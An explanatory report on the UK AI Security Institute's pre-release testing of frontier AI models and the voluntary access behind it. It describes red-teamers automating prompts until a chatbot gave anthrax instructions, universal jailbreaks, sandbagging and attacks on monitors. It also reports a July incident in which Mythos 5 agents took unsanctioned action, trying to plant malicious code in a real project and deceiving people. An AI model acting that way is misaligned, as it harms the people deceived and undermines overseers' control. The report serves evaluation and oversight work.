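# Britain's Testing of OpenAI and Anthropic Models Before Release

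## What Britain announced and how testing before release works

On 12 October 2026 the British government said that its AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced AI models, would keep its access to the most powerful models before their developers release them. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), credited several weeks of work with the companies and the US government. He said the institute's scientists were already evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement made news because the access had recently faltered. Early in September Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month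 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials check new models before the British did, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The US government then reportedly reversed its position, according to a Telegraph article cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) on the morning of the announcement.

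The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Testing before release means an outside body evaluates such a model before the developer makes it available to customers. In Britain this depends on voluntary access, which the developer grants by choice or agreement and no law requires.

### The AI Security Institute

Ministers set up the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. They gave it its present name in February 2025, as the technology secretary told the UK Parliament. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper explains that a state should do this work because most evaluations of advanced models were taking place inside the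 companies that made them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Governments also closely guard the knowledge needed for some tests, such as judging whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would really help an attacker.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of its kind. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts the staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. Press accounts of roughly 100 employees probably count only the technical staff. The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. A New York Times report from May, reprinted as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gives total funding of £360 million, presumably over several years, compared with about $10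 million in 2026 for the American equivalent. These sums are small compared with the AI companies' budgets. Pay below the institute's most senior posts reaches at most £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers left multimillion-dollar packages in industry to work there.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell run the AI Security Institute as its two directors, and they used that job title in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) had already addressed de Zoete as director on 7 September, in a letter complaining that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting. The June advertisement described two equal leaders: a director responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer responsible for the science. Jade Leung, who had helped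 build up the research as chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute probably now belongs to the centre of government, although in October its home page and the page carrying its directors' letter still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which joins the prime minister's staff to the core of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also issued the October announcement, which suggests that the move has happened and the web pages are out of date. The new office also houses the AI Taskforce,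 which is in charge of the government's AI strategy and is headed by the civil servant Ollie Ilott, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

The institute has no power over companies, despite its closeness to the prime minister. According to its founding paper, it "is not a regulator", does not aim to certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model or block a launch if the tests go badly. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in April that British policy has been to regulate most AI at the point of use. This leaves the legal powers with regulators of particular fields, such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. Narayan has told a parliamentary committee that the institute complements these regulators with a deeper understanding of models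 before deployment.

In line with this position, the minister's message to developers on 12 October was a request: "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the access the government had just announced did not rest on any such law. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, noted that Narayan would not guarantee that the access would be permanent.

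Companies have reasons to cooperate. Skilled attackers test their models at public expense, including some who know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know, and the companies can tell customers that someone independent has examined the models. But these reasons are self-interested, and a company can reconsider them with each new model.

### A test, step by step

The developer first gives the testers a version of the model. Companies keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so this version is usually near-final and may differ slightly from the one customers later use. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, includes an evaluation of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model usually stays on the developer's own computers, and the testers access it remotely.

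Before testing starts, the two sides agree on which risks the testers will examine, how long they have, and who may see what. No statute sets these terms, so they can vary between companies and even between models from the same company, and the public rarely learns them. The terms greatly affect how informative a result is. A developer with a launch date may allow little time, and a short test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous much more easily than it can show that the model is not. The security rules protect the developer against leaks of an unreleased product. They also protect the institute against its sensitive questions ending up in the company's training data, which would spoil later tests.

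Then the testers measure dangerous abilities. The founding paper named four areas of interest: help to malicious users (in cyber crime, biology and chemistry, for instance), harm to society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, where human overseers can no longer constrain what a system does. In the simplest method, testers put hundreds of questions to the model and a program marks the answers. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it measures knowledge rather than practical skill, and a person who knows the theory of a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out. So the institute also sets long tasks, for which it runs the model as an agent, meaning that the model works through many steps, using tools, with little human direction.

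Much of the agent work in cyber security takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers measure how well a model can carry out an attack. One of the institute's exercises reproduces a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times reported would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Testers can see how far the agent got before it stalled, which tells them more than a pass or a fail. However, the result depends on how much computing they let the agent use. The institute has found that raising the usual caps changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A score on a range is therefore best read as the minimum the model can do with that amount of computing and those tools.

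Testers look at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, as well as what it can do, because a model may be able to do something and never do it unprompted. They might give an agent an ordinary research task and an opportunity to sabotage it, then watch for unsanctioned action, which is anything the agent does outside the limits it was given. Testers can't see this from a score, so they have to read the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and did. The institute has built software to help people get through transcripts that are too long to read unaided.

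The testers next examine the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They act as attackers, or a "red team", and try to get past these protections. In May, a New York Times reporter in London watched four of them test a chatbot that at first declined to explain how to make anthrax. They used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a full set of instructions. The same team had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours.

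Red teams mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The time they take to find one is a rough measure of how much trouble an attacker would have. Computer Weekly reported that this time had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. That is a real improvement, but several hours is not long for a determined group, and once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it.

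The testers report their findings to the developer, which still decides whether to release the model. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, the head of the red team, said of the companies. In an answer of March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister credited the institute with identifying many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. The institute also briefs ministers and the national security agencies, who may want to prepare for a new ability whatever the company decides.

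Some of the institute's findings appear on its website, and some appear in the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The rest stay private. According to Narayan, the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, many more than the handful with a published evaluation. In January, Narayan was asked whether the institute had received the latest models of four particular companies before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models are being tested. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from the institute's silence whether it tested a model.

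### How deep the access goes

"The institute tested the model" can describe very different things, depending on what the developer let the testers see.

Testers who use the ordinary interface have roughly the same access as a paying customer. If they get instructions for making a weapon, the finding is reliable, because an equally skilled criminal could do the same. They learn much less if they fail. The model may lack the information, it may have the information but refuse because of its training, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. All of these can look like the same refusal from outside, though they call for different levels of concern.

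A version without safeguards removes most of that ambiguity. The developer supplies the model with its filters off and without the training to refuse requests, so the testers can measure what it is able to do. If this version still cannot plan an attack, the model probably lacks the ability. If it can, the testers know what somebody could do after breaking the safeguards or stealing the model, and they can then attack the protected version to find out how likely a break is. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that American government testers also get versions with reduced safeguards. A failed test still does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have found the best way to draw it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has run an exercise comparing ten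 methods of detecting sandbagging.

Visible reasoning can help testers understand why a model behaved as it did, as well as what it did. Current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary of these steps or nothing at all. A tester who can read the full text may see that the model misread the task, that it had the answer but withheld it, or that it recognised it was being tested. Whether models recognise tests, and change their behaviour when they do, is one of the institute's research questions. The written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, which limits what testers can conclude from them.

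Internal documents cover what testers could not learn by questioning the model: how the company trained it, what the company's own tests found, how its monitoring works and who will receive the model. They also let testers examine the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Without the documents, testers can describe how the model behaved during the test but can say little about, for example, whether the company would notice a customer misusing it.

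Accounts differ on how much access the AISI gets. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to developers' approaches to development. Both could be true if companies share selected parts of their methods but withhold the core of the training process. The institute's access to monitoring systems seems deep in places, since it has published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. Without the terms of each agreement, an outsider cannot tell how much access the institute had for any particular test.

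### Why test before release

Most of these tests would work just as well on a model that is already on sale, but a developer can do more with the results before release. It can repair a safeguard before any criminal has tried it. Narayan made this case in December 2025, when CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* quoted him on understanding systems as they evolve, "not after the fact". The developer can also delay the launch, restrict the model to a few approved users or drop it, all of which are much harder once customers have built their business on the model.

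Early access also gives people other than the developer more time to prepare. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a few weeks' notice lets defenders act first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. At the time, the AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release, and that this had allowed risks to be identified in advance.

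How much the timing of testing matters depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it later, so a problem found after release may do harm but can still be addressed. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, cannot recall it, so testers who find a problem after publication can do little more than warn people.

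Testing after release also has advantages, because testers can examine the finished product instead of a snapshot and have no launch deadline. Some harms are also hard to detect in a laboratory. Under its founding paper, the institute was expected to study effects on society partly after deployment, using usage data and incident reports. The institute therefore tests models both before and after launch. The dispute of autumn 2026 was about the tests before launch, which can't happen without the developer's cooperation.

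### The American bodies

The AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. An update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the commerce secretary re-established the former US AI Safety Institute under this name in June 2025. Like the AISI, CAISI works through partnerships with the leading companies, which the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites as a strength. It has pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

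The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office that advises the president on cyber security and coordinates policy between departments. In June 2026 its head, Sean Cairncross, directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). Press reports also identify the ONCD as the office that asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold their new models back from the British.

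## 2023 to 2025: access built on voluntary promises

The British government obtained its first promises of access in the summer of 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that three leading AI companies would open their models to a government taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute that autumn. In November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where a larger group of companies and governments agreed to work together on testing. The access of the next two years grew out of that loose agreement.

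### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

The agreement came out of a session on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with nine companies, counting Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind as one. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. China had joined a general declaration on AI risks the day before, but the organisers limited this session to countries that already cooperated on security.

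The published text is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of the session. It records that participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Such tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement does not oblige companies to give anybody a model, or specify how early the tests should start, how long they may last or what the testers may see.

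The statement also divides the work by country. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Read literally, this leaves OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mainly to the United States, although each government remains responsible for protecting its own citizens from models in use there. This seems to have caused little trouble while both governments wanted the tests, but the question of which government should test first arose again in 2026.

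Sunak described the outcome in much firmer terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he argued that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Anyone who heard only Sunak could reasonably think that the companies had promised to submit their next models.

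Six days later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, how firm the promise was (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford said that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing the next generation of models before releasing them. But he added that this was "not a law", and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

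Clifford's reasons for involving the state included commercial pressure as well as the secret knowledge that some tests require. OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent about six months testing GPT-4, and Clifford doubted that it would feel able to wait that long again.

Officials were meanwhile negotiating separate access agreements with the three companies that had come forward in the summer. Clifford called the agreements "hugely complex", because they had to protect trade secrets and the security of the models. One term he disclosed was "logging-free access", under which a company would not use the testers' questions in any future version of its model. The government's principle was to test a model in the form the public would get, so it would need the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if the developer planned to publish them. It was asking these companies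 for little more than a customer's access, and not for their weights.

### Early doubts about access

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault (cited in Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). These questions were reasonable, since the institute had no legal powers and the Bletchley statement had not answered them. The government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and would expect developers to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind confirmed it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

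That spring, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get some models before their release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took this up in its *Third Report* on AI governance, published on 28 May 2024. The MPs wrote that the reports, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". They asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, name any developer that had refused, and give the developer's reasons. The technology department did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide (*Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*).

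The institute's own account was more positive. In UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), published about a week before the MPs' report, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. He confirmed that the institute had tested one frontier model before its launch, but did not name it. The first technical results the institute published, that same month, came from models already on sale. None of this contradicts Politico's report that other companies had held back.

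Anthropic gave a clearer sign of cooperation in June 2024. It gave the institute access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. A critic writing online, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that this access was as shallow as it could be, because Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. The critic was guessing from Anthropic's silence, and companies have other reasons to keep such terms private.

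By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, some before release and some after, and it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies it had worked with. The government did not answer the MPs until January 2025, after an election and a change of governing party, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025). More than a year after the Bletchley Park summit, the government was still working to secure access agreements with frontier developers, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

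### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes had agreed to be partners from the start, and in April 2024 their ministers signed a memorandum committing them to work together on testing. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their joint results on 19 November in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. These were the first shared results of this kind that the two had published, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, thirteen days after that model's release. In both cases the developer saw the findings before launch.

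Each institute ran its own tests with its own questions. The work was joint in that the two then compared methods and helped each other interpret the results. The American institute relied largely on public collections of problems, while the British institute used many tasks that it had written and kept private, so that a model couldn't have seen them in training. For the o1 tests, the American institute also brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the cyber security agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

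The tests of the Anthropic model covered biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards. The tests of o1 covered the same areas except safeguards. The institutes compared each model with similar ones already on the market.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model (November) | o1 | Best comparison model (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
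| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps mean little. In the American hacking test of the Anthropic model, for example, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40. Scores from the two exercises are also hard to compare. The comparison models in December were the same as in November, plus the upgraded Sonnet. None of these had scored above 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in the first exercise, yet one reached 46% in the second, most likely because the testers had changed the set-up, such as the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts. o1 may have scored poorly in software engineering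 partly because the version tested had trouble using tools. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a better-tuned version might do better.

Only the American testers published their biology findings. The British institute withheld its findings on both models, presumably because they related more closely to real weapons. In the American tests, the Anthropic model did worse than human experts in most categories of multiple-choice questions about practical research. When the testers gave it specialised software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Similar software also raised o1's scores.

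The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks against the Anthropic model's built-in safeguards and got past them in most cases. The British testers added jailbreaks of their own and got past the safeguards routinely. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that a company may have defences against misuse beyond those they tested.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers of their technical report on the Anthropic model not to treat the results as a sign that any system was safe to release. They had tested the model during a "limited period of access" and had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Users with more time and money would probably get more out of the model and find better ways round its safeguards. In its system card for o1, OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results.

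These numbers have long been out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The models of 2024 failed most apprentice-level tasks, but less than a year and a half after these tests, Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. The exercises stayed relevant longer as a precedent, because they showed that two governments could get an unreleased model at the same time, test it separately and report to the developer before launch.

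### A new name and two memorandums

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said its scientists worked on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human control over AI, and were not deciding "what counts as bias or discrimination". He also linked security to growth, since businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and assured companies that the testing was "not a barrier to market access".

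In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is true of most of the testing, but not of all the institute's work. In November 2023 Clifford had told MPs that biased AI was a safety risk. He also described the institute's demonstration at Bletchley Park of a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. In 2025 the government left questions about bias to other parts of the department. It also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

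The same press release announced the UK government's agreement with Anthropic, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of it concerns the use of AI in public services, science and the economy. In the one paragraph that mentions the institute, the two sides agree to "continue their research collaboration" through it, studying what AI systems can do and how to reduce their security risks. The memorandum does not mention unreleased models.

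The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. Its section on exchanging technical information uses even softer language. The two sides will collaborate to understand and reduce security risks, and this work "may include expanding the existing partnership" with the institute and developing "a new technical information sharing programme". The memorandum does not promise access before release either.

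Both memorandums are, in the same words, "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for separate contracts, which may include the access agreements that Clifford described in 2023. Any written promise to give the institute unreleased models is more likely to be in one of those agreements than in a memorandum about economic opportunities. The public has not seen the agreements' full terms, so it cannot check whether a company has broken them.

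This secrecy mattered in the case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. The public learned only in August that the institute had not had the model before its release. TIME magazine confirmed this in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, its report on an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, which accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges on AI safety. The accusation looks fair under Sunak's description of the Bletchley agreement, but it is much harder to sustain under the published statement, in which Google did not agree to submit every model, or any particular one. Hersey (2025) pointed out in September, in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, that no rulebook required developers to share their models for evaluation.

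Cooperation with Washington continued after the US changed presidents and renamed its institute CAISI. In the White House's September 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, the two governments agreed to advance the partnership between the institutes. They planned to work on common ways of measuring AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff.

In October an MP asked what effect compulsory testing before release would have. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the institute already tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, and had tested more than 30 since November 2023. That was about twice the total a year earlier. The institute now had regular access to leading companies' models and a close partner in Washington, but no law required the companies to keep providing models or the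 Americans to keep sharing their work.

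## April to August 2026: what the institute's tests found, and what went wrong

In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute used its voluntary access to test models and found that two could complete a simulated cyber attack that no earlier model had finished. In late July, during another round of cyber tests, the institute's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Five weeks later, Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute first.

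### The April test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to a group of technology firms through Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and repairing flaws in their software. The institute published its own results within a week, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Part of the evaluation used self-contained capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute grades them in four levels, from "technical non-expert" up to "expert". Mythos Preview solved the expert tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

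A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but attacking a company takes dozens of linked steps across many machines. The institute uses its cyber ranges to test whether models can do this. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps overall. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

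The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems and did not finish, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had directed it to do so and given it access to the network. The ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack and lacked security tools that many companies use. The model also was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

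### GPT-5.5 and the May update

Anthropic's lead did not last long. At the end of April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and beaten Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

The institute published an update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, on 13 May. By then it had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. This version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, making it the first model to finish both ranges. The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the numbers of attempts.

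| Model | Results published | "The Last Ones" | 95% interval | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 13 April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 13 May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 (11–60%) |

The newer Mythos Preview matters for testing before release because Anthropic had changed the model without announcing a new one. If a developer keeps improving a model after giving it to testers, the test results can be out of date within weeks, and the testers will only find out if they still have access.

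The institute also estimated how fast hacking ability was growing. It took a set of smaller hacking tasks, worked out how long each would take a human expert, and calculated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute thought the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

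These doubling times are rough. The institute had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of just 2.5 million tokens per task. Once a model solves every task, the tasks can no longer measure how much better it is than the last one. But METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, had found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks, so the finding of rapid growth is more credible than any exact rate.

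### What ten attempts can establish

Take the newer Mythos Preview's six successes in ten on "The Last Ones". Suppose that the model has some fixed chance of completing the range each time it tries. The observed rate is 60%, but a model with a true chance of 45% or 75% could easily have produced the same result. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval from a small number of trials, gives the range of chances that fit the result reasonably well. It uses 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, and its square, 3.84:

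- midpoint: (6 + 3.84 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 + 3.84) = 0.57
- margin on either side: 1.96 × √(6 × 4 ÷ 10 + 3.84 ÷ 4) ÷ (10 + 3.84) = 0.26

The interval therefore runs from about 31% to 83%. For the three successes in ten on "Cooling Tower", the same calculation gives about 11% to 60%. Over many experiments, intervals made this way contain the true chance of success about 95% of the time. The institute would need four times as many attempts to roughly halve the width of these intervals, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

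A single success in ten attempts is enough to establish that a model can do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's abilities. Even at the low end of the interval, an 11% chance per attempt, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. Trying again on a range with no alarms requires only more computing, but a failed attempt on a defended network might alert the defenders and end the attack.

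Ten attempts are much weaker evidence about which model is better. The two versions of Mythos Preview scored three and six on "The Last Ones", nine successes in 20 attempts. Dividing those nine successes between the versions at random would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also finished a range that the earlier one had not, but the scores on "The Last Ones" alone would not establish this. GPT-5.5's two results differ by one successful attempt.

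Failures are also hard to interpret. A model with a 20% chance of completing a range would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures would not show that it lacked the ability. The intervals cover only chance variation between attempts, and they are valid only if the attempts were independent and the set-up stayed the same. They leave out the larger uncertainty about how far success on an undefended range carries over to a real company.

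### What the results were for, and the sceptics

The institute uses these measurements to help the government prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state agency that publishes security advice for businesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarised the advice that came with the April results as strengthening basic security, such as installing updates, limiting who has access to systems and keeping thorough logs, and considering AI for defence. Organisations should have been doing most of this already, but the tests made it more urgent. The institute also started building harder ranges with active defences, since its existing ones were becoming too easy for the best models.

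Some people suspected that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview were a sales pitch. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS allowed that there could be some truth in this, but cited the institute's findings as a reason not to dismiss the warnings. An outside test is most useful for addressing this kind of suspicion, because the institute does not sell the model and had built the ranges itself. The Decoder reported that the security firm XBOW also tested the model, with a team of ten experts, and called it "a major advance" while noting limits.

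The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) doubted that Mythos was special. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, he pointed out that OpenAI's comparable model was on general release, and that a smaller, cheaper model could do just as well with more help from its user. If so, Anthropic protected the public less than it seemed to by restricting Mythos Preview. The hacking ability would be no less dangerous, though, because more people would have it.

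Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, concluded that the truth lay somewhere between marketing hype and a major shift. That understates the evidence. The models of 2024 struggled with apprentice-level puzzles, so a model that takes over a simulated network without human help is a large change. The sceptics' best argument is the institute's own caveat about defenders. A company with good monitoring might have caught Mythos Preview early in the attack, and nobody had yet tested whether it would.

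### The July incident

By July the institute was testing newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The US government had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In late July the institute ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes what happened.

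The institute made 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived real people in the attempt. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The institute wrote that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

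Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These rates are not a reliable guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The runs were also not independent, since an agent in a separate run left behind material that later agents found and used. The other five models had only 44 runs between them, too few to show that they would not take such action. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted that the institute did not name these five.

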